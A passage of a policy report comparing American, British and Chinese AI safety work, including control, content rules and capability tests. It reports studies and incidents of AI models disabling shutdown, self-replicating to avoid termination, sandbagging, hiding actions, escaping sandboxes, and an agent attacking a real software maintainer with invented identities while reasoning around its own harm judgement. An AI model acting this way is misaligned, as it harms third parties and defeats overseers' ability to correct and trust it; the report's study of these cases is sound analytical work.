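| Topic | In the official texts since June 2025 | Related work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons | Named in the mandate as "demonstrable risks" | CAISI's evaluations; the NSA's classified benchmark |
| Attacks on agents | Now "AI security" | CAISI's hijacking tests and agent standards |
| Agents that cheat | Absent from the mandate | A CAISI study, under agent security |
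| Misinformation | Marked for removal from NIST's risk framework | NIST's work on deepfakes |
| Bias | Diversity, equity and inclusion marked for removal; foreign political bias added | CAISI's tests of Chinese models |
| Interpretability and control | One recommendation in the Action Plan | The programme proposed for DARPA |
| Alignment and loss of control | Absent from the mandate and the five focus areas | At most indirect |

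The last row may understate what CAISI does. In the autumn of 2026 it published key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models. Britain's institute says dangers now appear at that stage, and a guide to training accidents has to consider models that do things nobody asked for. CAISI presents this work as incident response, a familiar branch of cybersecurity.

### Has the agenda ended?

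The United States arguably no longer has a national safety research agenda. None of the six tasks is about whether models do what people intend, and no American document ranks research problems and offers outsiders funding to solve them, as the Alignment Project did. The centre's leadership is also unsettled. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since PBS News said that staff were reporting informally to the White House, critics have feared that officials will soften warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons to suit the industry, according to Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026).

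Part of this case is weaker than it looks, because the halt in publishing that ABC News reported seems to affect assessments of individual models more than it affects the centre's guidance. The newest assessment on NIST's list is of a model from August.

The work supports the opposite judgement, that the agenda continues under security terms. The hijacking experiments and the testing agreements both began under the Safety Institute. IFP describes CAISI's job as "AI readiness", but it also wants the centre to answer when open-weight models become an unacceptable biological risk and whether foreign models contain backdoors, and a safety researcher in London could have written both questions.

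The second judgement is right about misuse and attacks on models, and readers who look only at the change of name will be misled. It is much harder to defend for alignment. Officials could cite the DARPA recommendation to justify funding alignment research, but no rule requires them to follow it.

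## Matching controllability with misalignment

The American centre's mandate does not include alignment, so the Western half of this comparison is mostly British. Chinese officials want AI to be *kekong* (可控), or "controllable", while British researchers worry that models will be misaligned. Writers in both countries describe much the same bad behaviour by models but place the fault differently, and a laboratory that followed the Chinese text would probably build different things from one following the British text.

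### What "controllable" applies to

"Controllable" is part of an official formula. Experts told CNR that China wants AI to develop in a safe, reliable and controllable direction, and in the preface to Framework 3.0 TC260 lists ensuring that AI is *anquan* and controllable as one of its guiding principles. Officials also use the word for things much larger than a model. Geopolitechs relays a comment by an official at China's national computer emergency response centre, who linked version 2.0 to a controllable "AI development ecosystem", which presumably includes companies and rules as well as software. In a heading on sandboxes, TC260 asks for a "controllable" regulatory environment, where the word refers to keeping the trial under control.

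The use of "controllability" that matters most to a laboratory is in TC260's box on unexpected behaviour by models. There, TC260 pairs two properties that researchers can test, the "operational controllability" of AI and its "interruptibility", meaning that a person can stop a system partway through a task.

The opposite word, *shikong* (失控, "out of control"), is just as broad. It describes a single machine malfunctioning in a place like a warehouse in the entry on groups of robots, and agents whose behaviour gets out of hand in the fifth principle. TC260 uses a longer phrase, 脱离人类控制, for AI that escapes human control altogether. Translating every *shikong* as "loss of control" will therefore make a faulty warehouse robot sound like a threat to humanity. The English phrase is also broad, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has proposed a scale that runs from "deviation"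 through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

Whether a model is controllable also depends on who is supposed to control it. A model that does whatever its user wants is aligned with that user, but a Chinese regulator would not call it controllable if the user could make it break the law.

### The Chinese provisions beside the British ones

Version 1.0 had no principle on loss of control. TC260 added one in 2025, and China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0. The current principle singles out agents that get out of control as a prominent risk, and ends with the aim of always keeping AI under human control.

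That last phrase has a close British counterpart. AISI's Alignment Team works on systems that "are not under human control" and that autonomously pursue a course of action that could cause egregious harm. Both definitions concern whether people control the system, and neither depends on the system's goals. However, TC260's principle also covers misuse, which can occur while a person has full control of the model. The British team leaves misuse to colleagues.

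The most detailed Chinese provision is an entry headed "behaviour departs from expectations". TC260 writes that, to complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may even deceive testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The table sets the examples from the entry's box beside British work, mostly from the list on AISI's blog.

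| Behaviour in Framework 3.0 | Closest British work | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| A model told to shut down disables the shutdown script and carries on | The agenda asks whether models try to preserve themselves; no headline on the blog mentions shutdown | Partly |
| A model notices that it is in a test and underperforms on purpose | A study of ten ways to detect sandbagging | Closely |
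| A model hides what it has done to get a better result | A July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability tests | Closely |
| A model breaks out of a test environment and enters real systems | SandboxEscapeBench, a March 2026 benchmark of whether agents can break out | Closely, though the benchmark tests ability |
| Training does not instil safety rules | The Alignment Team and the Alignment Project | Same subject, far more British detail |

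Controllability and misalignment match best on behaviour that makes tests unreliable, perhaps because testers everywhere encounter it. They match least on shutdown, which an official who thinks in terms of interruption would naturally put first.

TC260 attributes its examples to industry reports and names no model or laboratory. The shutdown case closely resembles an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model that Palisade Research, an American group, published in 2025. The box is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials take foreign findings seriously, but it shows little about what Chinese laboratories have found themselves.

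### Self-replication through the five questions

Self-replication is a convenient case for the five questions because laboratories in both countries have tested whether a model can copy itself. The entry on unexpected behaviour does not mention self-replication, but a model that spread to other people's machines would be taking permissions and resources without authorisation. The red lines that Shanghai AI Laboratory uses also include self-replication.

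The best-known Chinese experiment comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, where Pan Xudong and colleagues published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* in December 2024. They built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, and told them to copy themselves. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine. In one variation, the agent was told to copy itself if it found that it was about to be shut down. The group later tested 32 systems, and 11 copied themselves.

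The British counterpart is RepliBench, which the institute published in April 2025. It tests models on the steps of replicating themselves, which are obtaining money and computers, getting hold of the model's files, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. The best of five models passed more than half its attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The institute concluded that none of them yet posed a credible threat, partly because they struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long.

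The two teams agree on the risk that a model might spread to places where nobody can switch it off, and both would like to know that a model lacks this ability. The Fudan team announced in its paper's title that a red line had been crossed, and four months later the British team saw no credible threat, but these results don't contradict each other because the teams measured different things. The Fudan agents already had the model's files and a suitable computer, so they skipped the steps that gave the British agents the most trouble.

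A university team does the work on one side and government staff do it on the other. Neither the Chinese entry nor the British benchmark requires companies to test for self-replication.

The questions also expose a gap on the Chinese side. TC260's entry is about models that act without authorisation, but Pan's agents were following instructions. The experiment shows that a model can copy itself, which matters if a criminal gives the order, but it can't show whether a model would do so against its user's wishes.

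*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 paper by Zhang Boxuan, Shao Jing and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested agents on realistic jobs, such as balancing the load on a service, in which making some copies of themselves was legitimate. The team counted how often agents made more copies than the job required, including when threatened with termination. More than half of the 21 models exceeded the team's risk threshold. The team chose that threshold and designed the pressure, so the fraction does not estimate what happens in ordinary use. The team's explanation matters more for this comparison because it uses the same word a British alignment researcher would, attributing the excess copying to misalignment between the agent's objectives and the user's.

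The laboratory's broader risk tests that year also covered strategic deception. Most models stayed below its yellow line for both deception and self-replication, though some reasoning models crossed it.

British researchers have run their own tests of inclination. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as at an early stage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models, acting as coding assistants in a mock AI company, would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case of sabotage.

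### The July 2026 incident

Three months after that reassuring result, agents in a different British test acted against real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. The institute did 122 runs in total, using seven models. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most a model could do.

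In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, or about one in five. In the worst, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on an alert person.

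Staff noticed the incident on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. UK AISI attributes the incident partly to its own choices. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet, the monitoring was not designed to watch tests as they ran, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. That mistake only partly explains the incident, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

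TC260's Framework came out about six weeks after the report. Its second box, on AI systems that carry out cyberattacks by themselves, warns that faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations when limits on the model's behaviour, isolation of the test environment and real-time monitoring are all inadequate. That warning would also serve as a summary of the British institute's report. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, although TC260 refers to several tests, and the British agents used access that the institute had left open rather than breaking out.

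### Why Mythos 5 attacked

The institute then investigated why the model had done this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, began with the puzzling fact that Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the model had honestly mistaken them for characters, correcting the mistake should have stopped it.

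The team summarized the record of the worst run up to the point just before the model submitted its code, as testing software routinely does on long tasks. It then added as many as 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model carried on from there in a simulation without internet access. The team ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model, and separately asked each model whether an attack would hurt anyone.

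After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 correctly answered more than half the time that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 clarifications it still attacked in every trial. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials.

Most of the other models also showed a gap between answers and behaviour, but it depended on wording. When the team asked simply whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained only in three Anthropic models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

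Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that the models gave for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, none of which supported that conclusion. In 90 per cent of its answers on the point, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing notes for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the date was correct. The team found no comparably bad argument that the maintainer was real. It calls this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that drifts towards whatever conclusion would make it seem acceptable for the model to finish its task.

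This is plausible, and incompetence alone doesn't easily explain why the errors were one-sided, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. The proposed cause is less certain. The team suspects that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them complete tasks, but it had no detailed information about Anthropic's training and describes its evidence as indirect.

To check whether the July behaviour was a one-off, the team also ran eight models through 100 invented cyber challenges, each with a tempting outside target. Everything was simulated.

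| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs that attempted the full attack | Main reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
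| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might behave worse if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Anthropic models often suspected they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The experiment can't show whether the later models behave better or are better at recognising tests.

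GPT-6 Astra has the reverse problem. In 89 per cent of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that it often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as approval. It still continued, though less often, when its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

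Another weakness in the method is that the team used Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify what the models did, even though Opus 5 was one of the eight models tested. Anthropic's own analysis, published the same day, is not fully independent either, because the two groups shared their findings. The evaluation group METR is due to review the transcripts.

It is less clear how rare such behaviour is outside these conditions. After four similar incidents in tests by an outside partner, Anthropic searched its own records. In a second, closer scan of 9.2 million transcripts, it found no further case of similar or worse severity. In the four incidents, the instructions had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it had some reason to treat its targets as unreal.

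### Watching from outside or looking inside

Controllability and alignment are arguably separate research problems. Controllability concerns whether people can see what a system is doing, stop it and establish who is answerable, while alignment concerns the system's aims. CNR's summary of Framework 3.0 describes risks becoming visible and manageable, which would require little knowledge of a model's aims.

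The July incident gives this argument some support, because the agents were badly misaligned but still interruptible: staff could and did switch them off. An engineer concerned only with control would restrict network access, monitor runs live and consider most of the problem solved, and the institute has been doing such work. An alignment researcher would reply that these measures leave Mythos 5 itself unchanged.

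However, the Chinese text also addresses what happens inside AI systems. One TC260 entry blames unreliable safety mechanisms on poor alignment training and says that models fail to internalise safety rules. Another, on autonomous cyberattacks, describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms an intention to attack of its own accord. This language is evidence against the claim that Chinese officials care only about being able to shut systems down.

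British definitions of alignment include constraints from outside the model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) counts respecting the limits people have given a model as part of alignment. The institute also has a control team that plans for models whose goals have gone wrong.

China and Britain use similar vocabulary but give alignment different amounts of attention. TC260 gives insufficient alignment one sentence, in an entry otherwise about who can inspect or remove a model's safety rules. Elsewhere it warns that bad training data can damage a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal information, which makes alignment partly a matter of permitted content. Britain has a whole team studying whether training can make a system honest. The Framework's list of model risks never treats honesty as a property to be proved, although its complaint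 about models that deceive testers comes close.

The strongest reason to treat controllability and misalignment as one field of research is that, in practice, each depends on the other. Outside oversight often relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and bad reasoning can make a harmful act look innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in one of the company's own incidents, because the model had justified it. People who want controllable systems therefore have to study why a model reasons as it does. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, who studied GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, concluded that sandboxing and monitoring are increasingly critical, and a Chinese regulator would have started with those measures.

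Chinese officials and British researchers suspect a similar cause. TC260's entry describes models breaking rules to complete a task, and the British team suspects training that favours completing tasks over weighing evidence. Neither can determine the cause alone, because the evidence is in the developers' training records. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, so it is better placed than the British institute to test this experimentally.

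## Matching content security with Western work on model output

Chinese officials and British researchers describe misbehaving models in similar terms but disagree about what a model should write. In China, a large part of *anquan* is content security (内容安全), which means keeping AI output within legal and political limits. Sheehan and Singer say that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, while privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a supplementary role.

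This priority shows even in technical parts of the Framework. In its entry on injection attacks, in which hostile input takes over a model, TC260 warns that the model may get past its guardrails and output illegal information. A British tester would recognise the attack but would probably worry first about stolen files or the model helping with a crime.

### Filing before launch

China's 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures, requires providers to assess a generative AI service and file it with the CAC. Providers file through local cyberspace authorities before launch. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler local registration.

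By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 followed in January and February 2026 and 72 in March and April, according to two Digital Policy Alert notices, both titled *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The CAC also polices services after launch. A July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules.

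The first detailed criteria for the assessment were in TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 released in early 2024. SESEC describes it as the supporting standard for Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which requires the assessment. TC260 developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing, so a company that did not follow it would have to satisfy the regulator some other way.

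The English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups. Each developer has to write its own bank of test questions covering all of them.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
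| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Harm to other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, damage to health | 20 |
| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in fields like medicine and finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the bank must hold at least 2,000, and the developer must update it every month. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set covers subjects that an overcautious developer might block, such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The developer must also update a separate list of at least 10,000 keywords every week.

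### One test worked through

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot, and the pass mark is 90 per cent of answers containing none of the 31 risks. The company draws 1,000 questions at random from its question bank, and staff find that 936 of the answers are clean, so the chatbot passes with 93.6 per cent. The company then draws 1,000 questions for an automatic check using keywords and a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. This check finds 912 clean answers, so the chatbot passes again with 91.2 per cent.

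For the refusal tests, the company draws 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set, or 285 questions, and it refuses 287. It may refuse at most 5 per cent of the second set, or 15 questions, but it refuses 18, so it fails for being too cautious. If the company trains it to refuse less, it may start answering questions from the first set, where it has only two refusals to spare.

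The 90 per cent mark is an average over all the risks, with no weighting for how serious each one is. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum 50 on subversion, a draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. The chatbot could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5 per cent if all its other answers were acceptable. An inspector would presumably object, and the refusal test might catch the problem.

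A model that gives clean answers to 89 per cent of such questions on average would still pass a single 1,000-question check about one time in six by chance.

### The research that the tests require

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a developer with a badly trained model has to change the model itself rather than just add a filter. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the model on examples that people have labelled for safety, and at least one reviewer must approve each label.

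Classifier errors distort a model's score. If 940 of 1,000 answers are clean, a classifier that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean answers and misses 10 per cent of bad ones will count 893 + 6 = 899 as clean, one short of the 900 needed to pass. The company therefore has a reason to make the classifier more accurate, but also to make it more lenient, because each bad answer it misses raises the score. The check by staff is the main protection against a lenient classifier.

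Developers also have to screen training data. If more than 5 per cent of a sample from a source is "illegal and unhealthy" information, they must not use that source. After filtering, at least 96 per cent of 4,000 items checked by hand must be acceptable, as must at least 98 per cent of a tenth of the data checked automatically. For a large model, that tenth may contain hundreds of billions of words, so the classifier has to be accurate and use little compute.

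Researchers have also built benchmarks for values, such as FLAMES, which Shanghai AI Laboratory used to test SafeWork-R1. Such benchmarks need a definition of a good answer. The standard provides part of one, as it calls for developers to make output fit "mainstream perception" as well as common scientific knowledge.

In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated the standard, doubts that companies will follow such guidelines closely while they are rushing out new models.

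### Britain and the American neutrality order

Britain's institute has no equivalent programme because bias and freedom of speech have been outside its focus since it changed its name. Britain still regulates some output through Ofcom, the communications regulator, which handles illegal online content under the Online Safety Act.

The nearest American counterpart is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that it should not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas", and the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build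 partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A Chinese official could fairly point out that the American order also sets political limits on what models write. But the order applies to what the government buys, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell the same model to everyone else, whereas the Chinese rules apply to services for the public. The American order also sets no question bank or pass mark, and it lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

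American interest in model output now goes beyond purchasing. The Merits & Tree digest also lists a draft policy statement on the manipulation of AI output, which the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, published for comment in July 2026.

### How CAISI measures state narratives

CAISI approaches political content from the opposite direction, testing how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's (CCP) version of events. Its evaluators ask politically sensitive questions and compare each answer with a list of party talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of those points that the model agrees with, averaged across questions. An answer that agreed with one of five listed points would score 20 per cent.

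CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek found that the V3.1 model aligned with misleading talking points in 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The American models scored 2 to 3 per cent. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that, overall, DeepSeek gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" responses as the American models.

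CAISI repeated the test that November on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI reports a score of about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. It used a larger set of questions the second time, so the DeepSeek and Kimi scores are not comparable.

Results differ between languages even though the Chinese standard requires tests in every language a service supports. Perhaps developers concentrate on Chinese, the language their regulators read. Chinese training text may also contain more of the official account.

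CAISI calls a high score "censorship", but on its definition a model that refused to answer would presumably agree with no talking points and score zero. The score therefore measures propaganda better than it measures refusals. It also covers only one government's narratives, so American models' low scores do not show that they are politically neutral. The US government also uses the results in its contest with China. In the NIST release on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". None of this makes the figures wrong, and other researchers can run similar tests because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

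### Does content work crowd out research on severe risks?

None of the standard's 31 risks is about cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of control. A company can therefore pass every test without learning whether its model is dangerous in those ways. Graylin's contacts said that leading Chinese developers mostly treat safety as compliance. If so, much of their safety teams' work will depend on the tests regulators set.

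The formal tests take little staff time, however. For a text-only service, staff check 1,000 answers, 600 refusal questions and 4,000 items of training data. At a minute each, that is about 93 hours, or less than three weeks for one person. Labelling data and monitoring a live service cost much more, but a company the size of Alibaba could pay for all of it and still run a team on severe risks. It is more plausible that content security crowds out work on severe risks at small companies, or where managers turn their attention elsewhere because they feel they have dealt with safety once the filing goes through.

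The standard's list of drafters is also evidence against a strict division of labour. It includes Pan Xudong, presumably the Fudan researcher who ran the self-replication experiments, since Fudan is one of the drafting organisations. It also lists a Wang Yingchun, which is the name of the Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher who praised the Framework's principle on loss of control. These experts evidently worked on both subjects, though nobody can tell how much more they would have done on severe risks without the content rules.

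Regulators have also begun to look beyond content. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* reports that TC260 has a new working group on AI security, chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 89 member organisations that include Microsoft's and Amazon's Chinese businesses. The group considered two mandatory standards at its first meeting. One, for AI companions, covers content, data security and over-reliance on AI. The other, which the CAC proposed, sets rules for agents, including human intervention in high-risk operations and an emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that it was too early for binding rules on agents. If the agent standard is adopted, the crowding-out argument will be somewhat weaker, because compliance will require work on controlling agents.

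### Do the tools carry over?

Screening training data is the best candidate for a match. A developer that already samples sources, runs classifiers over them and discards the bad ones can also remove dangerous chemistry. Sheehan and Singer note that Framework 2.0 recommended that developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The British institute's results on protein models suggest that such filtering can work, at least until someone trains the model further. Keywords will be less useful here than for politics, because a dangerous laboratory procedure can be written entirely in ordinary words.

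Some parts of the standard already address ordinary security. For example, developers must check models for backdoors and monitor input for injection attacks. They must also announce rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited requests, and the same system could flag someone who keeps asking about pathogens.

CAISI's DeepSeek tests are the strongest evidence against carry-over. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's "most secure" model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests in jailbreaking tests, which use tricks to get round a model's safety training, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That model appears to be R1-0528, which CAISI later called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Whatever DeepSeek did to shape the model's political answers did not make it hard to misuse.

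One reply is that CAISI tested a downloaded model, without the filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. The missing filters matter for judging the service, but they don't help the claim about training, and people who download the weights get no filters either. A better reply is that the two tests differ in difficulty. Political questions are usually plain, and the standard's question banks do not have to include clever attacks such as jailbreaks. If regulators added them, developers would have to build defences that also help against severe misuse.

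Values training may not carry over even to other tests of values, as SafeWork-R1's mixed results suggest. Good answers may also be weak evidence of good behaviour, since Mythos 5 carried out an attack that it had called harmful. A bank of 2,000 questions, with one graded answer each, would not detect such a mismatch between answers and actions.

### Why content is the hardest item to share

Two laboratories can share a test only if they agree on which answers are right. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Two recommended none and instead described the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. The third recommended some but added praise for official initiatives. A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard puts Uyghur cultural preservation under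 "undermining national unity", so it is safer for a chatbot to evade the question.

CAISI would probably give such answers the opposite grade, so a developer that improved its score on the Chinese test could lower its score on the American one. Technical cooperation would not resolve that conflict. British or American researchers who helped improve a classifier for "subversion" would also be helping the censors, even if the classifier had other uses.

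China Media Project goes further, questioning whether Chinese and Western developers mean the same thing by "safety". It points out that 10 of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments had also contributed to the content standard. This overlap is a good reason to read the commitments carefully, but it doesn't show that the signatories had only political content in mind, since the pledge closely follows the Seoul commitments on severe risks.

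CSET notes that the privacy, copyright and algorithmic bias risks in China's TC260-003 standard are widely recognised internationally. Discrimination accounts for nine of the standard's 31 risks, but the British and American agendas have moved away from it.

Labelling AI-generated content is the easiest part to share. China's labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, has been mandatory since 1 September 2025 and covers both visible labels and hidden data in the file, according to a guide by Tech Jacks Solutions. Hong, the expert who commented on Framework 2.0, told China Daily that China's labelling matched international best practice. The CAC, which enforces the rules, cracked down on false information spread without AI labels in February 2026, according to Merits & Tree. NIST's work on detecting deepfakes deals with a similar problem.

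The shared research questions are practical, such as whether a label survives when someone crops a picture or copies a text into another program, and how often a detector mistakes human work for a machine's. Researchers can answer them without agreeing on which pictures or texts a government should allow. They would need to be more careful with hidden data that identifies the person who made a file as well as the service that produced it, because a government could use it to trace its critics.

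## Matching the tests for dangerous capabilities

Severe capabilities are easier to measure jointly than political content, because two laboratories that disagree about what a chatbot should say on Uyghur culture can still agree on whether a model broke into a server. Both sides also worry about much the same capabilities. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), nearly all the safety policies that AI companies have published set triggers for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests for hacking, biological and chemical capabilities. The testers differ over how much capability is too much, and over whether to measure a model with its safeguards on or off.

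### Cyberattack and weapons in the Chinese documents

TC260's Framework 3.0 lists three cyberattack entries among its application risks. One, on the spread of attack skills, warns that AI greatly lowers the technical barrier, so someone can carry out a complex attack by describing it in ordinary language, or build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. Another says that defences are falling behind, because protection based on fixed rules and known malware samples may fail against attacks that adapt. It adds that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace, which probably refers to countries as well as companies. The last covers agents that start an attack by themselves. Its box reports that, in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations without help.

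A British tester would accept most of this. But none of the three entries specifies a level of ability at which a developer must act, so no test result could show that a model had failed.

Version 1.0 of the Framework warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. A year later, version 2.0 advised filtering out weapons data. Other Chinese government texts have covered these risks less consistently. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes an arms control white paper that appears to be the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention AI. The newsletter suggests that the drafters may simply have wanted to show off China's leadership of an international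 workshop on AI and chemical safety, since other government bodies have raised the biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework supplies the thresholds that TC260 leaves out. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in 2025 and released version 2.0 in July 2026. It is voluntary, and it resembles a company's safety policy more than a research agenda because it connects test results to release decisions.

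Like the laboratory's 45° roadmap, the framework has red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. The lines divide models into three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can release the model with standard measures.
- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation.
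- In the red zone, it should restrict release or even development.

If a model lands in too high a zone, its developer is supposed to reduce the risk and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators decide the zone from test results, the deployment environment (where the model runs and who oversees it) and the threat source (who or what might cause the harm). The tests measure only the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do without added safeguards. A model that writes good attack code might therefore be yellow if its developer can watch every user and red if nobody can.

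Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to seven risk areas and found every recent frontier model in the green or yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed it for biology and chemistry. The paper also tested for deception and self-replication.

### Ten models against 32 targets

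The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways AI could make cyberattacks worse. A model could help a human attacker ("uplift") or carry out the whole attack itself (autonomy).

The uplift tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. British and American evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much a model would help a person. In these tests AI agents worked alone, so the results show which technical skills a model has, and only indirectly how much it would help someone.

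To test autonomy, the team used PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated targets. Seventeen are single machines with one publicly known flaw. Seven are networks of several machines. Most of these networks include machines with no flaw, so the agent first has to work out where to attack. Five are chains, in which the agent has to take over one machine to reach the next. The last three sit behind a web application firewall, which filters hostile traffic.

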